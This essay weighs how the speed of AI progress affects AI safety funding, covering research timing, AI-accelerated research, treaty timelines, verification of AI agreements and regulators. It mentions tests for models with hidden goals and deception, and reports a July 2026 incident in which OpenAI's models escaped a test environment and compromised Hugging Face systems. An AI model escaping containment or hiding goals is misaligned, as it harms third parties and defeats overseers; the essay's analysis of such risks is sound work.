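Even a large, well-trained field needs time to do its research. If the experiments don't depend on each other, a rich funder can pay to run them all at once, and little is lost if AI progress is fast. But when each result depends on the one before, extra money can't fully make up for having fewer years.

### When to do which kind of work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked whether an hour of work does more good early or late. His reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", his term for people's inability to see distant problems clearly enough to aim at them. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that the danger came from another kind of system, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation would have done more.

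Ord also gives four reasons to start early. Course setting means changing what a field works on, which helps more the longer the field keeps going. Self-improvement means lasting gains in ability, such as from earning a degree or running an organisation better. Growth means using today's work to get more work done later, by investing money or recruiting people. Serial depth is the number of steps that must be done one after another.

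He was writing about when to work, but the same reasons apply to a funder comparing slow and fast AI progress. Money spent now on course setting, self-improvement or growth has more time to produce benefits if AI is slow, while money for specific research is better targeted if AI is close.

Ord thought nearsightedness could cut the value of specific research to less than a tenth of what the same work would be worth later. But he was looking 25 to 35 years ahead, and in most of today's slow scenarios AI arrives sooner than that. If value falls by a constant percentage for each year AI is away and reaches a tenth at 30 years, research done now keeps about a third of its value if AI is 15 years away and four-fifths if it is three years away. Research is then worth about 2.5 times as much in the fast scenario as in the slow one. Part of that difference comes from crowding, because Ord's tenth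 also allows for work that other people would have done anyway, so a funder who has already adjusted for crowding should use a smaller ratio.

A funder can also avoid the problem by waiting. Research done in 2038 on systems that arrive in 2040 is about as well aimed as research done in 2026 on systems that arrive in 2028. A funder therefore has good reason not to buy specific research now for a distant deadline, but nearsightedness is a poor reason to think money is less useful if AI progress is slow. Ord makes an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or gives the subject enough academic credibility to attract other researchers.

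### Steps that have to follow one another

Ord compares serial depth to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. In AI safety, a team might want a test that reveals whether a model has a hidden goal. It would first train small models with hidden goals it had chosen, and use them to design the test. It would then have to wait for a more capable generation of models to see where the test fails. However many researchers the team added, it couldn't fix those failures before anyone had seen them.

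Suppose the project has four such stages. Each needs six months of thinking and waiting that nobody can divide up, plus two team-years of work that several teams can share. With N teams, the project takes 4 × (0.5 + 2/N) years:

| Teams | Years to finish | Team-years paid for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 24 |

With only three years available, a funder could barely finish the project, and it would cost 2.4 times as much as doing the same work over ten years. If each stage took at least a year regardless of funding, the project would take at least four years.

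Ord is less certain about serial depth than about any other factor he discusses. The business examples he knew covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't tell how much earlier research should start because of serial depth, or whether starting early was worth the risk of working on the wrong problem. If safety research also needs only a couple of years, serial depth hardly favours slow worlds, because even a three-year world has enough time. Basic research may well involve longer chains of dependent steps than business projects, but a funder should ask applicants to name the steps and explain why each must wait for earlier ones.

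A field can also become more or less serial as it grows. In their 2022 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer suggest that progress might break big problems into pieces that many people can work on, or leave a few hard problems that only a few people can solve. They were unsure which effect was stronger and assumed the two cancel out.

### How quickly research goes out of date

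Cook and Corlouer also asked how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if advanced AI didn't arrive until 2050. They guessed between 1% and 30%. If a share s is still useful after n years, and the research loses the same proportion of its value each year, then

annual loss = 1 − s^(1/n)

Over the 28 years from 2022 to 2050, this gives a loss of about 15% a year at the pessimistic end and 4% at the optimistic end. Their calculation divides by 38 years, which makes the annual loss look smaller. For the field's whole stock of research, which in their model includes the skills of its researchers, they assumed a loss of about 3% a year.

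| Annual loss | Still useful after 3 years | Still useful after 15 years | Advantage of the fast world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 8% | 7 to 1 |
| 4% | 88% | 52% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 3% | 91% | 64% | 1.4 to 1 |

They expected influence over AI companies to fade much faster, by half every 2.8 years, partly because other developers may overtake the ones that safety advocates know.

Research on today's models probably goes out of date faster in slow worlds than these averages suggest. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin summarises Ord as saying that the field may need conceptual breakthroughs if scaling up hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or middle 2030s. So current methods are more likely to have stalled and been replaced in a slow world than in other futures. General methods for testing AI systems might remain more useful after such a change than findings about today's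 models.

In the earlier model of compounding, ageing lowers c, to between about −4% and −16% for a result that nobody builds on. If other people's effort grows at 20% a year, the fast world's advantage for that result rises from 11:1 to between 18:1 and 79:1. These are worst cases, because most good research leads to more research before it goes out of date. They apply best to narrow studies of one generation of models, which a funder betting on slow progress should mostly leave to others.

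### Can AI replace the missing years?

Fast AI progress leaves few years for safety research, but AI may let researchers do much more in each of them. Cotra compares the speed-up at Anthropic to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that the company could have matched it by hiring any number of people. This matters a great deal for serial work, because extra staff can only divide the work within a stage, while faster thinking also shortens the work that can't be divided.

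Cotra's tenfold figure is for researchers' labour, and overall progress at Anthropic has only about doubled. Experiments also need computing power, and new ideas get harder to find. In her simplest model, labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so ten times as much labour with no extra computing power gives about 3.2 times as much progress. If safety research worked the same way and had ten times the labour from the start, it would make nine or ten years of progress at the old pace in three years.

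The evidence for such a large effect is still uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study, but much of its unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators tentatively credit AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Their estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if they include other companies' models.

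By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end. AI has automated some parts of the work, but people remain involved. Both companies could be right about themselves, but a funder shouldn't assume that every safety group will get the speed-up reported at Anthropic, especially if the best models stay inside the companies that build them.

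The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much it can shorten a research project. Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of work that AI can do ten times as fast as people and two years of waiting, perhaps for new models or for results from the outside world. With AI, the project takes 0.8 + 2 = 2.8 years, which is short enough to finish even if AI progress is fast. If four of the ten years are waiting, the project takes 4.6 years, and AI that works a hundred times as fast as people would reduce that only to about 4.1.

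### Problems with checkable answers

AI has saved the most time where a computer or an expert can check the answer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* names mathematics and computer science as fields where reasoning alone can produce a breakthrough. In February, Google DeepMind (2026) described a mathematics agent that can work without waiting for an experiment. It writes a solution, uses a second component to look for flaws, and revises until the solution passes or the agent reports failure.

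By July, AI had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry, by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. Since then, AI has solved many more long-open problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The time people have spent on a problem is therefore a poor guide to how much longer it will take. If a safety problem amounts to proving a precise statement, a funder no longer has much reason to think that solving it requires slow AI progress.

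Ord was impressed by the result, but he told Wiblin that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Someone also has to choose interesting questions and sometimes invent a new subject, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In July, Ord thought AI hadn't yet shown that kind of creativity. It might soon, but the distinction matters for safety research, where people still disagree about which precise statements would mean an AI system is safe.

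Some safety problems do have good measures of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce faults such as deception and flattery, and measured their progress on public benchmarks. The best of their methods beat ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The comparison favoured the agents, because each researcher offered one idea after at most eight hours' work, while the agents could keep improving their scores. Even so, a funder could already use such agents to do a lot of routine safety work in the time available if AI progress is fast.

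### Problems that need judgement

Other safety problems have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) divides research tasks into crisp ones, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, and fuzzy ones, where they may not. Fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment than in research on making AI more capable. A developer can measure whether a model writes better code, but can't safely give an advanced model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or staged tests, and judge how well the results apply to the real system.

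Running more AI agents doesn't necessarily improve that judgement. If five independent studies each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden goal, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But agents built from the same model may share a blind spot. If there is a 5% chance of a blind spot that makes every study fail, the chance that all of them miss the goal is at least 5%, however many studies the funder pays for. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice.

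In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Albert Einstein's work in 1905. Alignment researchers can't rely on the same process, because the observation that proves them wrong might be a catastrophe. They can still learn from failures in weaker systems, and slow progress gives them more time to do so. Ord warns that if AI made five years' progress in one year, society might skip the manageable failures that would otherwise lead to better safeguards.

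This is the best remaining argument that research money needs years to work. It applies to fewer projects than it would have in 2014, because AI can now do much of the proving, coding and testing that used to take up researchers' time. It also depends on people using the extra years to look for mistakes, since ten years of studies that all share one false assumption could make researchers more confident without making AI any safer.

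### Handing unfinished research to AI

The 2025 essay *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a long project may be useful even if its researchers run out of time. People can direct capable AI systems better towards a line of research that is already partly developed. Without such work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The essay's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. On this view, theory that would take people decades to finish is worth starting even if capable AI is two years away.

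One reader of the essay objected that AI companies will decide what most of their agents work on, so a theory their leaders don't respect may get no computing power. Another replied that outside researchers can continue their own projects with publicly available models. That works only while companies keep selling access to models close to their best, and if progress speeds up, even a 90-day lag could leave outsiders with much weaker systems. Unfinished work could also do harm if it points AI researchers in the wrong direction, or if people can't tell whether the AI has completed it honestly.

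A further reader accepted that half-finished theory is better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines make it about ten times less useful. Let h be the share of a project's value that survives when its researchers have to hand it over unfinished. The earlier formula for a project with lead time L then becomes

expected value = V × [P(T > L) + h × P(T ≤ L)]

If h is zero, a ten-year project is worthless in a three-year world, so funding it does more good in the slow world, however crowded the field is there. If h is a tenth, the slow world's advantage is only 10 to 1 before crowding, and it would disappear if crowding made each dollar there do a tenth as much good. If h is a half, the advantage would disappear if each dollar did half as much good. Anyone who thinks AI can take over unfinished research should therefore be much less confident that long projects are valuable only in slow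 worlds.

But h must vary a lot between projects. If a later AI could reconstruct ten years of human theory in an afternoon, having the theory already written down would save only an afternoon. Early work keeps more of its value if it helps people choose the right question, helps them check the AI's answer, or records something that no one can go back and observe. One of the essay's readers gave the example of research on human ageing, where scientists have to follow people for years and each extra year gives a future AI more data. A safety funder could pay for similar records of how people's reliance on AI changes over time. A future AI might have fifteen years of those records to analyse if progress is slow but only three if it is fast, and it couldn't recreate the missing years.

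## How long international agreements take

AI may speed up research, but it can do less to hurry governments that distrust each other. If a treaty limiting dangerous AI takes ten years, money spent on it does good only when AI progress is slow. Past agreements give a rough idea of how long such a treaty might take.

### Ten agreements and their dates

| Agreement | First serious proposal | Negotiation begins | Signature | Entry into force |
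|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1953 | 1954 | October 1956 | July 1957 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968 | 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1969 | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
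| INF Treaty (American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles) | 1979 | 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 1981 | 1982 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 1954 | 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force |
| Ottawa treaty (anti-personnel landmines) | 1992 | 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2019 | 2022 | September 2024 | Requires five ratifications |

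The first two dates in each row involve some judgement. For both test bans, the count starts in 1954, when India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. For the Montreal Protocol, it starts when general talks on the ozone layer began. Formal talks on the protocol itself began only in December 1986, and counting from then would shorten the negotiation from five years to nine months.

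In calendar years, the median wait was 3.5 years from proposal to negotiation and 3 years from negotiation to signature. The median time from first proposal to signature was 7 years for all ten agreements. The nine agreements other than the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty took a median of about 15 months after signature to enter into force.

Of the ten agreements, only the IAEA statute went from proposal to signature within three years, and eight did so within fifteen. But six were signed within three years of the start of negotiations. Even if AI progress is fast, there might be time for a treaty if serious negotiations started almost immediately.

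The table contains no failed negotiations, so it makes diplomacy look quicker than it is. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed. Talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. Since 1993, governments have discussed a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, but they have not agreed on a text. If one serious attempt failed for every one that succeeded, the chance of a signature within fifteen years would be 40%, not 80%.

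### What takes the time

Governments first have to agree that there is a danger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers disputed this for years, and most governments accepted similar estimates of the damage only after repeated scientific reviews.

Agreements also need ways to detect cheating. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in 1958 to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Negotiations then stalled for years over how many inspections each side would allow on its soil. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

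Some verification methods need practice before governments will trust them. Britain held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites around 1988 to 1990, to see whether it could prove its compliance without revealing secrets. This example comes from *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* by tomsmilton, who runs Amodo, a British company that develops verification methods for AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) reports that new ways to verify missile limits helped make the INF Treaty possible.

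Ord's favourite example, which he describes in the interview with Wiblin, is about nuclear bombers. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces in the open, where the other side could see them from above. Ord thinks people find ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time, and he complains that many who call AI verification impossible have spent less than a day on it. The idea also needed political willingness, because at first neither country wanted to destroy aircraft it had already paid for. Ord suggests that two sides could one day destroy matching numbers of AI chips.

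National parliaments can further delay a treaty after it is signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, and the US Senate approved it only five days before it took effect. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it.

Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for leaders who want a deal. Soviet negotiators walked out of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty less than three years later. Funding arms-control research in 1983 could not have brought about that change of leader.

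### Whether crises or groundwork make treaties fast

Negotiators finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in about ten days in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments. But they had been arguing about test bans since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a partial ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis. The crisis probably explains why the leaders settled in 1963, but they could settle so quickly because of the earlier work.

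The Montreal Protocol followed a similar course. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, which alarmed the public. By then governments had been negotiating for three years, and two months earlier they had signed a general convention on the ozone layer. Without that convention, they would have had to begin by deciding who should negotiate and on what terms.

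*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001 as evidence that even rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly when a threat is large enough. The UN Security Council ordered every country to act against terrorist financing within three weeks of the attacks, but many of the order's terms came from a convention that governments had finished in 1999.

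Some agreements were fast because governments left out inspections or went ahead without major powers. The Biological Weapons Convention took four years from proposal to signature, but it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on to run a huge secret weapons programme. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister challenged other countries to sign a landmine treaty within about fourteen months, and 122 did, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A similar treaty on AI would do little to limit the most advanced systems if the United States and China refused to join.

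A crisis could produce an AI treaty even if AI progress is fast, but the treaty would probably be simple and rely on existing methods. More demanding terms need more preparation, and slow progress leaves more time for it.

### How long AI verification would take

Some methods of verifying an international AI agreement could be used now. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers don't need new technology either. But a count doesn't reveal what the chips are computing, and most of the other methods the paper examines would need years of research.

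One promising device is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building a meter into new chips would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to become common enough, or 5.5 to 8 years in total.

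The last four years of that estimate depend on how fast the world buys chips. If total computing capacity doubled every year, chips made before the change would provide a quarter of the total after two years and a sixteenth after four. Rapid growth helps, although a sixteenth of the world's capacity might still be plenty for a secret project.

Harack and colleagues assess whole agreements rather than single devices. They judge that countries couldn't reliably verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after five years of serious effort. Limits on AI weapons would remain hard to verify even then, because armies don't want foreigners examining their equipment. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack wrote that existing technology was a good enough start for ordinary commercial models, but that a more robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

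These estimates assume that people are working hard on the problem, but hardly anyone is. In August 2026, tomsmilton estimated that about 15 engineers worldwide were working in the field full time, and that less than £15 million had been spent on technical research for international agreements. tomsmilton's company stands to gain from more spending, but even if the true figures were several times higher, the effort would still be tiny. If serious work begins in 2027, the five years end around 2032.

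Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes an early pilot in which the company intercepts data from a rack of chips and repeats some of the calculations to check that the chips did what their owner claimed. A start-up called Lucid Computing is also testing other methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them. Baker and colleagues warn that countries could probably get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress, so trials like these matter more than further designs on paper.

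### Where AI diplomacy stands

The most ambitious current proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for it on November 30, 2026, and wants it agreed while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under the compact, people would be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers would report risks and incidents, independent experts would check developers' work, and the technology would be kept from bad actors (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

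Burnham told Parliament that these principles were the start of a conversation, according to Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own dedicated AI law. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

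President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Yet the American government has been talking to China. In May, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) noted that earlier dialogues between the two countries had failed. By late September they had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

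Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, though Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China shortly before. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. Harack and colleagues' findings suggest that each would struggle to check whether the other was complying.

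UN talks move more slowly. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first full session in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet next in New York in May 2027, according to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026).

Governments are still somewhere between the first and second columns of the table for a treaty that limits the development of advanced AI. Leaders have discussed the danger, but they aren't negotiating a text. If the first serious proposals date from 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, governments moving at the median pace would sign a treaty in 2030. They could agree on a shared statement of principles much sooner. A verified limit might well take longer, because governments would have to develop the verification methods as well as negotiate.

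### What an early grant could change

This evidence suggests that a strong AI treaty probably requires fairly slow AI progress. It doesn't show that a grant made in 2027 would make the treaty more likely, because a treaty might take fifteen years for reasons unrelated to money.

Suppose a treaty needs both reliable verification and leaders willing to sign. Without a grant, verification will be ready at the start of 2034. With one, it will be ready at the start of 2032. Leaders become willing in some year from 2030 to 2039, each equally likely, and sign that year if verification is ready. The grant's effect depends on whether they stay willing or lose interest after a year:

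| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Gain in the chance of a treaty in time, if leaders stay willing | Gain if they are willing for only one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2033 | 40 points | 20 points |
| 2039 | 0 points | 20 points |

If leaders stay willing to sign, the grant determines whether there is a treaty only if AI arrives in 2032 or 2033. If AI arrives later, they sign anyway, on average about eight months sooner because of the grant. If leaders lose interest after a year, the grant raises the chance of a treaty by 20 percentage points however late AI arrives, because verification is ready in two more of the years when they might be willing to sign. The case for funding treaty work when AI progress is slow is therefore much stronger if political opportunities are brief, as they may be after a crisis or under an unusually cooperative leader.

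The gains are smaller if governments would have paid for the research anyway. If they would have finished it by the start of 2033, for example, the grant saves only one year, and the gain falls from 20 points to 10. Few governments pay for this research now, but that could change quickly if G20 countries adopt anything like Burnham's principle of independent checks.

Ready-made verification tools could also do more good than the example suggests, by making leaders willing to sign an agreement. Harack and colleagues think this happened with nuclear missiles, but it isn't clear that it would happen with AI. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no clear consensus on how much having these tools ready would change public debate and decisions.

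Better verification might help an agreement last, too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed either side to leave with six months' notice. Computing power would also keep growing while a country paused its AI development, so a rival that cheated could catch up faster each month.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years of growth in computing power, it would need less than six. Each country therefore has less time to respond to cheating, so both have to spend more on monitoring, until the cost exceeds what they gain from the agreement. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the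 agreement worthwhile for almost 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement not worth signing.

These estimates depend on assumptions about computing power and national interests that nobody can measure well. Still, the result gives funders a reason to prefer cheap verification methods over elaborate ones. It also casts doubt on plans for long pauses. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan uses as an example, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than 32 months. To sustain that pause, they would need much cheaper monitoring or some other change in the terms.

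### Philanthropy's part in past treaties

The Pugwash conferences are the clearest early example of private money in arms control. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference, which brought 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to his birthplace in Nova Scotia in 1957. At a conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed, automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries to catch underground nuclear tests. Within months, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few.

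That is good evidence that the meetings carried an idea into Soviet policy. But the 1963 treaty permitted underground tests, so it didn't use the detectors. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives contacts like these substantial credit for changing Soviet positions. On a more sceptical reading, Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend and both leaders already wanted a deal after the missile crisis, so the private meetings may have been a convenient channel for governments that would otherwise have found another.

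The landmine campaign had a more visible effect. Six charities launched it in 1992. Over the following years, sympathetic governments and foundations, including George Soros's Open Society Institute, helped fund it. In 1997 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. Some scholars credit the campaigners with turning a military question into a humanitarian one. Others emphasise the Red Cross's influence and Canada's decision to bypass the usual UN talks, where any country could block progress. Since governments paid for part of the campaign and then negotiated the treaty, nobody can say exactly how much the foundations' money achieved.

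In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

A smaller project from the 1980s is closer to what an AI safety funder might do. Governments had argued for decades over whether the Soviet Union would allow foreign monitoring near its nuclear test sites. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and used private donations to install earthquake detectors near the main site in Kazakhstan. American scientists were soon working there. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments held a joint experiment, measuring nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

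The charity's project showed that one supposed obstacle to a comprehensive test ban could be overcome, at a time when the American government had little interest in a ban. The project didn't produce the ban itself, which countries signed only in 1996, after the Cold War. A funder could attempt a similar project by paying American and Chinese engineers to test monitoring equipment together in an ordinary commercial data centre before either government is ready to negotiate.

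## How long regulators take to build

A country can regulate AI without waiting for others to sign a treaty, but three steps still take time. Legislators have to pass a law, officials have to set up a body to apply it, and that body's staff have to become skilled enough to catch problems that companies miss. The steps don't always come in this order, and a grant that speeds up one may not speed up the others.

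### Drugs, aircraft and reactors

American campaigners began pressing for pure food in the 1870s, according to a history from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress passed a law in 1906, but companies could still sell a drug without showing that it was safe. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) describes a former shirt salesman who sold a weed extract as a diabetes treatment. Officials took him to court with the death certificates of people who had used it, but the jury sided with him because the government had to prove that he meant to defraud his customers.

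A stronger bill reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. Then 107 people died from a medicine that contained a chemical related to antifreeze, and in 1938 Congress made companies show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1960, Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on further changes. PharmTech's *FDA marks 100 years of drug manufacturing oversight* reports that his bill was making no progress until Americans learned in 1962 that the sleeping pill thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects in Europe.

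An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the agency's existing powers to keep thalidomide off the American market. Congress nevertheless passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, not just that they were safe. The thalidomide scandal determined when the law passed, but much of its content came from Kefauver's hearings, where witnesses had spent two years explaining that the evidence that drugs worked was usually poor.

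The agency then needed people who could judge the evidence. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to check 4,000 drugs that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 on proof of safety alone, according to an FDA chronology. The agency was still acting on the results in the 1980s. Complaints about slow reviews lasted until 1992, when Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees. The fees paid for 60% more reviewers, and the agency met nearly all its new deadlines.

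Aviation regulation started faster, partly because manufacturers and airlines wanted federal rules to reassure passengers. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, and the Commerce Department certified its first aircraft the following March. But the United States didn't have a single agency in charge of its airspace until 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people.

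Nuclear licensing also began quickly. Congress allowed private reactors in August 1954, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued its first permits to build them in 1956. The commission had run the government's own nuclear programme since 1947, so it already employed many of the country's experts. It also had to promote nuclear power, and critics doubted that it could honestly promote the industry and regulate it. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

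### Europe started with a law

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but most of its rules were to apply later.

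| Part of the Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Full enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

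The first formal amendments to the Act set the new high-risk dates, which are listed in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the rules for stand-alone systems would have applied. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules applied. The Commission had requested the standards in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. Lawmakers also wanted to make compliance cheaper, so the missing standards may have been partly an excuse, but companies would have struggled to follow the rules without them.

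The delay matters less for catastrophic risks than it seems to. The EU's AI Office supervises the most advanced general-purpose models, and ComplexDiscovery reported in the summer that the amendments did not change its enforcement date. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, and that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

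### Britain started with testers

Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, tested publicly available models in April 2024 and published the main results that May in its *Fourth progress report*. Its first published tests therefore came about a year after the government announced the taskforce.

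The government could move this fast because other people had already trained the experts. techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* lists the taskforce's early partners, which included Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals, now METR. Philanthropists had paid for much of the early work at such groups. Those grants became far more useful once a government wanted the expertise, as advocates of funding for slow-progress scenarios predict, but this took only a few years.

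Britain also set up its AI Security Institute without passing a law. The institute became competent in about a year, but it can't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The government announced plans to regulate advanced AI in July 2024 but had still introduced no bill when *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* appeared. That summary points out that companies can decline the institute's tests and reject its findings. The institute stresses that its tests are not safety certificates. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, questioned both voluntary testing and how much such tests can achieve.

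### American bills in December 2026

The American government has also begun by acting without a law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give officials up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by January 31, 2027. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

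*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
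| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

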